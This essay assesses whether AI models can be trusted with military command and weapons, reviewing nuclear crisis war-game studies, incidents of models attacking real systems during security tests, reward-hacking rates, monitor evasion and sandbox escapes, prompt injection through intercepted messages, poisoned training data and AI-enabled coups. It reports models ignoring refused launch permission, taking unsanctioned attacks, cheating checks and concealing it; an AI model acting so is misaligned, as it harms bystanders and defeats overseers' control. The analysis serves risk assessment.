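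Lamparth and colleagues also found that models could not reflect differences in players' backgrounds. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a staff with ten simulated officers. A real staff benefits when a logistics officer and a former diplomat disagree, and ten copies of one model with different job descriptions may produce much less disagreement than people with those backgrounds would.

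### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. On every turn, each side went through three steps.

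1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. It chose a public signal, which announced what it meant to do, and a private action, which could be something else.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne assigned these options values from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450, but did not include the numbers in what the models were shown. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side received notice that this had been an accident.

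| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, if each model's game against itself counts as two. On that count, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. These differences are too small to rank the models, but all three used nuclear weapons in most of their games.

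Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and 18% of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

Differences between a model's signals and its actions show how it might mislead people on both sides. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once it reached the middle of the escalation ladder, its action was more violent than its signal in 70% of cases. If a government gave such a model command, its diplomats could be promising restraint while the model ordered its forces to do more.

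### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no explicit deadline and 12 did. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four games against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won six of eight games. Its median peak on Payne's ladder rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, beyond the threat of a strategic strike.

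If GPT-5.2's appearances were independent, a split between one in six in open-ended games and eight in eight in games with deadlines would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. However, the games with deadlines also had particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, which may explain part of the change. Either way, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 too timid, without seeing how differently it could behave when an ultimatum was about to expire.

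The accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action to full nuclear war, ranked 1,000. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, ranked 950, in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign, ranked 725, in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

This makes GPT-5.2's record only somewhat less alarming than the 14% in the table suggests. An expanded nuclear campaign already means many nuclear explosions. A leader who goes to the second-highest rung of the ladder is also relying on nothing going wrong there, which real armed forces can't guarantee.

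The unintended escalation in 86% of the games came from accidents that Payne's program caused at random, so these accidents don't measure how well the models controlled themselves. Some press coverage misread this rule. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that the 86% figure meant that models went beyond what their own reasoning called appropriate.

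### Five answers to the same question

A 20-turn game is realistic in that each move depends on the last, but it is hard to repeat often enough for good statistics. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models a very large number of single questions. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which also works on planning software for the Pentagon. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

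In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

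These rates are far lower than those in Payne's games, but the models' answers often changed between runs. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models showed little preference for any position, so the shuffling explains little of the inconsistency.

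A model can be this inconsistent even when it usually gives the same answer. If it gives one answer 85% of the time, all five runs will produce that answer in only about 44% of cases. That would be tolerable in a tool that suggests restaurants, but it is much worse in military command, for several reasons.

Successive orders have to be consistent. If a model decides to threaten conventional force and an hour later, on the same reports, decides to threaten nuclear force, the units that began carrying out the first order will be in the wrong place for the second. An enemy trying to interpret these moves could also mistake a random change for a deliberate escalation.

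When the model only advises, people can ask again until they like the answer. If it recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once. The officer can then show that output to the commander as support.

Inconsistency also makes rare behaviour hard to find in tests. If a model recommends nuclear use in 1% of cases, there is about a 61% chance that 50 tests will miss it. Testers need about 300 runs of the same kind of case to reduce that chance to 5%. If the model then made 100 such decisions with direct control, there would be a 63% chance that it would order nuclear use at least once.

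Consistency alone doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. But a bad answer is easier to catch when a model gives it every time it gets the same question.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A staff that used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would get frequent warnings of nuclear threats, and nobody knows whether those warnings would be good forecasting or a stereotype from the training data.

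### An opponent that can't hit back

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests the newest models of any of these studies. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource over ten rounds, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance and asked the model to advise Alpha on the last. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or morality.

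The table shows how often five of the nine models recommended a launch in English, with 30 runs for each case.

| Model | Alpha is losing badly | The sides are level | Alpha is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

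Models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek launched in 83% to 100% of the English runs. The last column is the most revealing because Alpha would have won that game anyway, so a model that launches there is killing a whole country just to remove a last bit of uncertainty.

Touchent also translated the prompt into Japanese. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the sides were level and from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53% to 13% when Alpha was winning. The models that launched nearly every time in English did so in Japanese too. The language Sonnet reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched 93% of the time if told to write its analysis in English and 37% of the time if told to write it in Japanese.

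Without an instruction about which language to use for notes, the model's rate of nuclear launches in that case was 40%. Adding the instruction more than doubled the rate, and few staff officers would think to test for this effect. In an alliance, an American and a Japanese officer could also put the same question to the same model and get opposite advice.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results can be compared directly.

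| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, single escalation questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, Alpha already winning | 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even so, a range from under 2% to 100% is too wide to treat this model's tendency to escalate as a fixed trait. An army would have to test the model with the exact instructions it planned to use.

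### What fifty words can change

If instructions matter this much, better instructions should help. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested two simple ways to limit escalation.

One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability. If two fragments have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the ratio between them is four to one. Halving the temperature squares that ratio to sixteen to one, so the less likely fragment comes up about 6% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks the most likely fragment almost every time.

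The other remedy was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One version summarised research on escalation. Another asked the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others. A third asked it to write down strategies for de-escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
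| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Note on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Note on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about how to avoid escalation had a large effect, whereas giving it facts about escalation had little. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This is sensible advice for a staff that already uses a model, because the remedies take little effort and some of the frightening results from other games probably come from prompts that nobody designed to encourage restraint.

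The improvement from better prompts is a weak argument for giving a model command. The best prompt reduced the escalation score on the last day from 11.1 to 6.5, but the countries still escalated in every condition. There were no nuclear strikes with that prompt, but there were only ten simulations. If a quarter of all such simulations led to a nuclear strike, a set of ten would still contain none about one time in 18.

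Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is the peaceful one. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 of Touchent's English runs with Alpha ahead, so a lower temperature would not have produced a milder answer. Prompts can push a model either towards or away from escalation. The pressure sentences of Jensen and colleagues raised DeepSeek's share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether 50 words about de-escalation would restrain GPT-5.2 when a deadline was about to expire, which is when a government would most need them to work.

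The escalation score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved anything, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a country that surrendered on the first day would score very well. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to attack, and it lost. A prompt that makes a model milder in every situation doesn't teach it when to give way and when to stand firm, which a commander has to know.

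### Civilians and refused permission

Command includes setting limits on how forces fight, and a model can score low on escalation while still ordering illegal attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) therefore examined which targets models selected. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 crisis simulations set in three regions. All three models broke the law of war's requirement to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

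Drinkall also scored each attack by the civilian casualties it might cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. People may also accept more civilian deaths as a war goes on, which is one reason armies set written limits in advance. A model that relaxed those limits turn by turn would defeat their purpose, and an officer who reviewed only the first day's orders wouldn't notice.

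The models chose from a prepared list that included civilian targets. A headquarters should leave civilian targets off its list, but this works only for those that somebody has labelled correctly. The school in Minab, for example, would have stayed on the list, labelled as a military compound.

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models obey when denied permission to act. In 14,400 simulated runs, they put 12 models in charge of decisions with catastrophic consequences, including whether to launch a nuclear strike in war. Some models launched the strike even after a supervisor had refused permission.

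The models' behavior depended heavily on how clearly the rules required that permission. When Xu and colleagues made permission mandatory, GPT-4o broke the rule or the order in at most eight of 1,000 runs in each war or laboratory scenario, and in some scenarios it never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to act in any of the war scenarios.

A rate of eight in 1,000 is better than the headline result suggests, but still far too high for nuclear weapons. If a force refused permission 100 times, the probability that the model would ignore at least one refusal would be about 55%. The obvious answer is to give the model no means of launching on its own, by requiring a key held by a person, so that it can't launch even if it ignores a rule in its prompt to wait for that person.

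Claude's refusals are welcome when the decision is about a nuclear strike. In an ordinary battle, they would create a different kind of danger by suddenly leaving a unit without a commander.

### What a game can show

The models may have been role-playing. Touchent framed the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game called an academic simulation may be playing as anyone would in a game of conquest. Payne's prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and one scenario stated that the rising power might never have such an opportunity again. When a model wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was an asset, or that it had to seize the moment, it was partly repeating its prompt.

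Role-play can't fully explain the models' behaviour, since Rivera and colleagues told them that the consequences were real, though a model may still have recognised a world of countries named after colours as fiction. Even if the models were role-playing, that offers an army limited reassurance. Anyone who can get round a refusal by calling the question a game can do so in a headquarters, and staffs run simulations on the same computers they use to plan operations.

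A written list of options can lead a model to give answers it otherwise wouldn't. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The distortion was modest, with models choosing the added option in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or add conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In Payne's games, the list can't explain the lack of concessions, because it included eight of them.

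People also escalate in war games. Proud Prophet, a Pentagon war game with senior American officials in 1983, ended in all-out nuclear war. Human players know that nobody will die, and bold moves make the game more interesting. Rivera and colleagues note that people in comparable games have tended to be more cautious than their models, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players answer the same prompts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a rate of 86% is worse than generals would produce under the same rules.

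In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an account of the study for general readers, Payne writes of wanting to know why the models acted as well as what they did. The models gave reasons for their moves, but those reasons may not be what produced the decisions. In Touchent's English runs with Alpha ahead, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases in which its reasoning contained moral words, and in 11 of the 17 without them. The association is strong, but it doesn't show that moral language causes restraint because, as Touchent points out, the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

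The cause of the escalation is also unknown. The results for GPT-4-Base suggest that safety training reduces it, but Payne's paper raises the possibility that training on human feedback produces some of it. A critique in War on the Rocks finds this possibility reasonable but argues that the games reveal more about models in games than about human nuclear crises. Both effects could be real if the training suppresses casual violence but produces escalation under pressure. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, but their full title still includes the answer "We Don't Know". Without an explanation, developers can't be sure that a fix in one scenario will work in another.

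In some games a model also decides what happens, as when Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to describe the consequences of each day's actions. If that model describes a naval exercise as a grave provocation, the simulated countries will respond to it as one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this kind of problem escalation through adjudication, and also warns of "decision laundering". That phrase fits a headquarters that runs a game, likes the result and then cites it as independent support for a plan it already had.

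All the models in these studies now have successors. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) pointed out in March that Payne had not used the companies' best versions even then, and that the scenarios were extreme. Newer models may well do better. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nuclear strikes in the neutral scenario fell from 1.2 per simulation to none. But progress has been uneven. GPT-5.2, a much later model, launched in every one of Touchent's English runs. There seems to be no public test of the current leading models in a comparable crisis game.

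Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented argument that outsiders can check. Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for failures in models that influence decisions. This seems right, because a failure in a game is more informative than a success. If a model ignores a supervisor's refusal, its developers learn that it can do so under some conditions, which is a good reason to keep it away from weapons until they understand why. Good behavior, even in 1,000 games, may be due to how those games were worded.

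## Safety tests and incidents that bear on trusting a model with weapons

The games show what models choose when the countries are imaginary. In 2026, several general models broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents had nothing to do with war, but they are evidence about the danger that a model will act outside its instructions, beyond the danger of ordinary error.

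An ordinary error is a mistake about facts, such as taking a bus for a military truck, and better data or a second look can correct it. A general model might instead get the facts right but pursue something other than what its developers or users intend, which AI researchers call misalignment. An enemy might also manipulate it, or it might obey a small group that wants to seize power.

Giving a model direct control of weapons such as armed drones makes all of this worse, because the model can then hurt people without first persuading someone or breaking into another system. A model that can only write text has to take one of those steps, and each attempt can fail or attract attention.

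### How a model learns to cheat

Developers train AI agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding them when they pass an automatic check. If a model can pass the check without doing the work, it gets the same reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. The safety startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that this behavior often comes from training and can be a large source of misalignment.

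Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

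Suppose a headquarters requires its model to look at a recent picture of each proposed target before entering "no civilians seen" in a form, but the model can fill in the form without looking. If it handles 200 targets a day and cheats at the rates Gray Swan measured, the best model would make one or two false entries a day and the worst about 126. The real rates could be quite different, since nobody has published such a test for targeting. A false entry is worse than a blank one, because the next officer will think somebody has checked.

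Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI found that the models did not reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

The choice of model matters a great deal, but an army's options may be limited. A force that wants its own copy in a bunker, out of reach of jamming and foreign companies, might well pick an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. iAfrica reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. An army could train such a model further, but it would have to test the result itself.

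### Models that kept attacking

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models were taking security tests that required them to find a piece of secret data on a practice network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

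Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it had found a replica of the entire internet, but stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

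Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its September assessment describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

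Evidence in war is usually ambiguous. A model ordered to destroy a fuel depot by dawn might treat every sign of civilians there as an enemy trick. That would be the same mistake Mythos 5 made, but here it could kill people.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between copies of a model and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A search of about 481 million records, many from tasks unrelated to hacking, found no other case as severe. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, though they offer little evidence that models plot against their owners. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That reassurance doesn't apply to a weapon system, whose users would instruct the model to attack.

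### Right answers and wrong actions

AISI had its own incident in July 2026 while testing models with internet access and some safety filters switched off, conditions that its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

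The follow-up is more worrying than the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools, so the model's actions could not affect anyone. Statements were added to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such changes, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

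When the researchers stopped and asked Mythos 5 directly, with most of those changes in place, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they gave that answer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

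An army would have to test a model by watching it work through long missions. The obvious test, describing a strike and asking whether it is lawful, takes far less time, and a good model may get nearly full marks on it. But the AISI results suggest that the same model could behave differently ten hours into an operation that isn't going well.

The same team then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason the models gave when they held back.

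| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
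| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters at least as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted or encountered practical difficulties. A model that refrains from harm because harm is difficult might stop refraining once it has the means, and direct control of weapons would provide those means.

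### Watching a model at work

A force that doesn't fully trust a model can monitor it. The usual method, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is to have a second model review the first model's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

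Reading a model's written reasoning reveals little about a decision that the model can make without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student at most six minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on the research.

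AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without the usual safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. If all the other runs counted as attempts, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

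A human on the loop also monitors only actions. An operator watching twenty drones on a map can see one turn towards a village, but not whether it is avoiding a radar or targeting a house. Reading the model's reasoning would help if the reasoning were honest and complete. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors that read reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. Its live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and only live monitors are useful for weapons because they can block an action as it happens.

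### Hostile text and poisoned training data

An enemy can misdirect even a model that has the right goal by using prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the model is supposed to read. The model then follows the instruction as if it came from the user. This can happen because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material as text, and it has no fully dependable way to tell them apart.

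Headquarters are unusually exposed to this because much of their work is reading material the enemy has written or handled. Staff feed in intercepted messages, captured documents, social media posts and photographs with signs in them. Suppose a model is summarising 60 intercepted messages about an enemy brigade, and one contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave out the fuel depot. If the model follows the instruction, the summary omits the depot and nobody at headquarters knows that anything is missing. If the model controlled weapons directly, a hidden instruction might redirect an attack. The enemy can plant an instruction without breaking into the network, by letting somebody intercept a message.

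An officer who found a line in a captured letter ordering the reader to shell the next village would not carry it out, although people fall for false documents too. Copies of one model in ten headquarters might also respond identically to the same message.

The best models now resist most such attacks. In Gray Swan's tests, reported by iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. An enemy at war can try far more than 15 times. If each batch of 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success, 100 batches would have about a 90% chance of compromising Argon at least once. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a model that resists one attack may well resist similar ones. But an army also has to expect better attackers than those in a test.

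The sensible precaution is to have one model read the enemy's material and another draft the plan. The first may return only a few fixed items, such as a place, a time and a number of vehicles. The second works from those items and never sees the original text. The enemy can still falsify these items, but it can't use them to pass an order to the second model.

An attacker can also poison a model's training data by planting examples in material that developers will later use, so that the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or image. In October 2025 AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. General models learn from more public text than anyone can read.

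Narrow models are vulnerable in a similar way if an army retrains them on pictures from the front. An enemy could paint a symbol on its wrecks for a few months, until the recognition program learns to classify vehicles with that symbol as destroyed, and then paint it on working tanks.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Developers have to search for it deliberately or control where the training data come from, and an army that buys a finished model usually can't control the data.

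### A thousand weapons and one model

The more weapons a model directs, the worse its failure can be, whatever the cause. Suppose 1,000 weapons each have a 1% chance of failing on a mission, and their failures are independent. On average 10 will fail. There is about a 96% chance that between 4 and 16 will fail, and the chance that all 1,000 will is negligible.

Now suppose one model directs all 1,000 weapons and has a 1% chance per mission of failing in a way that affects every weapon. The average is still 10 failures per mission, but in 99 missions out of 100 no weapon fails, and in the other all 1,000 do.

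| Arrangement | Average failures | No failures | More than 20 failures | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent weapons | 10 | 0.004% | about 0.15% | practically never |
| Ten independent models with 100 weapons each | 10 | 90% | 10% | practically never |
| One model with 1,000 weapons | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

A single model would look excellent in trials because fifty exercises would more often than not miss its failure, as with the rare nuclear choices in the crisis games. Independent weapons would produce several failures in nearly every exercise. An army that compared average failure rates would see no difference between the two, and one that counted exercises without failures would choose the single model, which is more dangerous.

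The harm from a total failure depends on the weapons. A city goes undefended for a night if 1,000 interceptors don't launch, but 1,000 attack drones that attack the wrong side of a river could cause one of the worst massacres of the war, and it might be over before anyone understood what was happening.

Weapons that run the same program, like identical drones in a swarm, don't fail independently, even if each has its own computer. All 1,000 can then behave like the single model in the table, though no central system directs them. A narrow guidance program has this weakness too, but its failures do less harm. If it fails in fog, the drones miss their trucks, whereas a model that chooses targets can send all of them to the wrong place.

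Using ten different models should help, as the middle row shows, although small disasters would be more frequent. How much it helps depends on how different the models are. AISI found unsanctioned attacks by models from more than one company, and companies train on overlapping data with similar methods. A cap on how many weapons one order can release is cruder, but it works even when all the models fail together.

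### Forces that always obey

The remaining danger exists even when nothing fails. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a state.

Their argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. Anyone who wants to take or keep power illegally needs soldiers to occupy the parliament and officials to run the ministries afterwards, and these people can refuse. If a plot needs 20 unit commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all 20 would obey only about 1% of the time. Replacing them with AI systems that obey whoever holds the top position would remove that obstacle.

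Davidson and co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or a general could openly insist on systems loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty. This would work like the hidden triggers described above and be just as hard to find. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable models and use them to plan the coup.

Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard against coups. They have carried out many, and officers tend to join a coup they think will succeed rather than decide independently. Developers could also train military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, as Davidson and co-authors recommend, and such a force might resist a coup better than frightened conscripts would. But a model can misjudge whether an order is legal in the middle of a battle, and citizens would need a way to check that nobody had removed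 the training to refuse.

A more practical reply is that automated forces still need many people, who can also refuse. Somebody has to charge, arm, repair and launch the drones, and even the best swarm trials had a crew of about a dozen behind one operator. For now this is a strong reply, and an AI-enabled coup is mostly a future danger, but the reply gets weaker with every job that armies automate.

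The argument also applies to quite simple technology. A guidance program that follows whatever its pilot marks can follow a protester as well as a tank. The danger depends on how few people have to agree, so a thousand cheap drones under one loyal officer could be more useful to a plotter than a highly capable planning model that needs a whole staff to cooperate.

### How far the objections go

The tests are artificial, as their designers acknowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that their results extend beyond security exercises. The models worked without their usual safeguards, on tasks that required attacking something, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. The percentages are therefore unreliable as forecasts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, but attacked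 in 1% or less of AISI's exercises. The tests' artificiality is a much weaker reason to think the behaviour can't happen outside a test, because the original incidents affected real people and companies.

Isolating models from the internet is a better answer. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off as intended. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Armed forces have long run closed networks and can probably isolate a model better than a company's testing contractor can.

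However, closed networks can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment that same month. In another AISI test, two OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older one always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended, so the result doesn't show that they could take over a well-guarded military network.

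The bigger limitation is that isolation can only keep a model away from things it doesn't need. It protects people quite well from a planning model, which doesn't need a connection to any weapon. But it can't separate a model with direct control from the weapons, because that model has to be able to reach them. Such a model usually also has to read reports from outside the network.

Newer models misbehave less in several of these tests. In Anthropic's replication, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). One of the newest models also has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

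But the trend has not been steady. Among OpenAI's models in the AISI exercises, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its successors. Newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in a safety test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety") reports OpenAI's more reassuring finding that its more test-aware models heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. So the improvement is probably partly real. It is a better reason to give newer models more office work than to give them weapons, because a rate that has fallen from 80% to 30%, or even to 1%, would still be far too high for unauthorised attacks.

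Unless a model is far more capable than people, keeping it away from weapons makes it more likely to be caught, because it must take extra steps to reach them. If a monitor misses 45% of hostile steps and a model needs four of them to reach a weapon, it gets there unnoticed about 4% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. A model that already controls the weapon needs only one step, which the monitor would miss 45% of the time. For a model far more capable than people, withholding weapons could well give a false sense of security. If it were capable of seizing power, it might not need to be given weapons, because it could break into military networks, earn money or persuade people to help.

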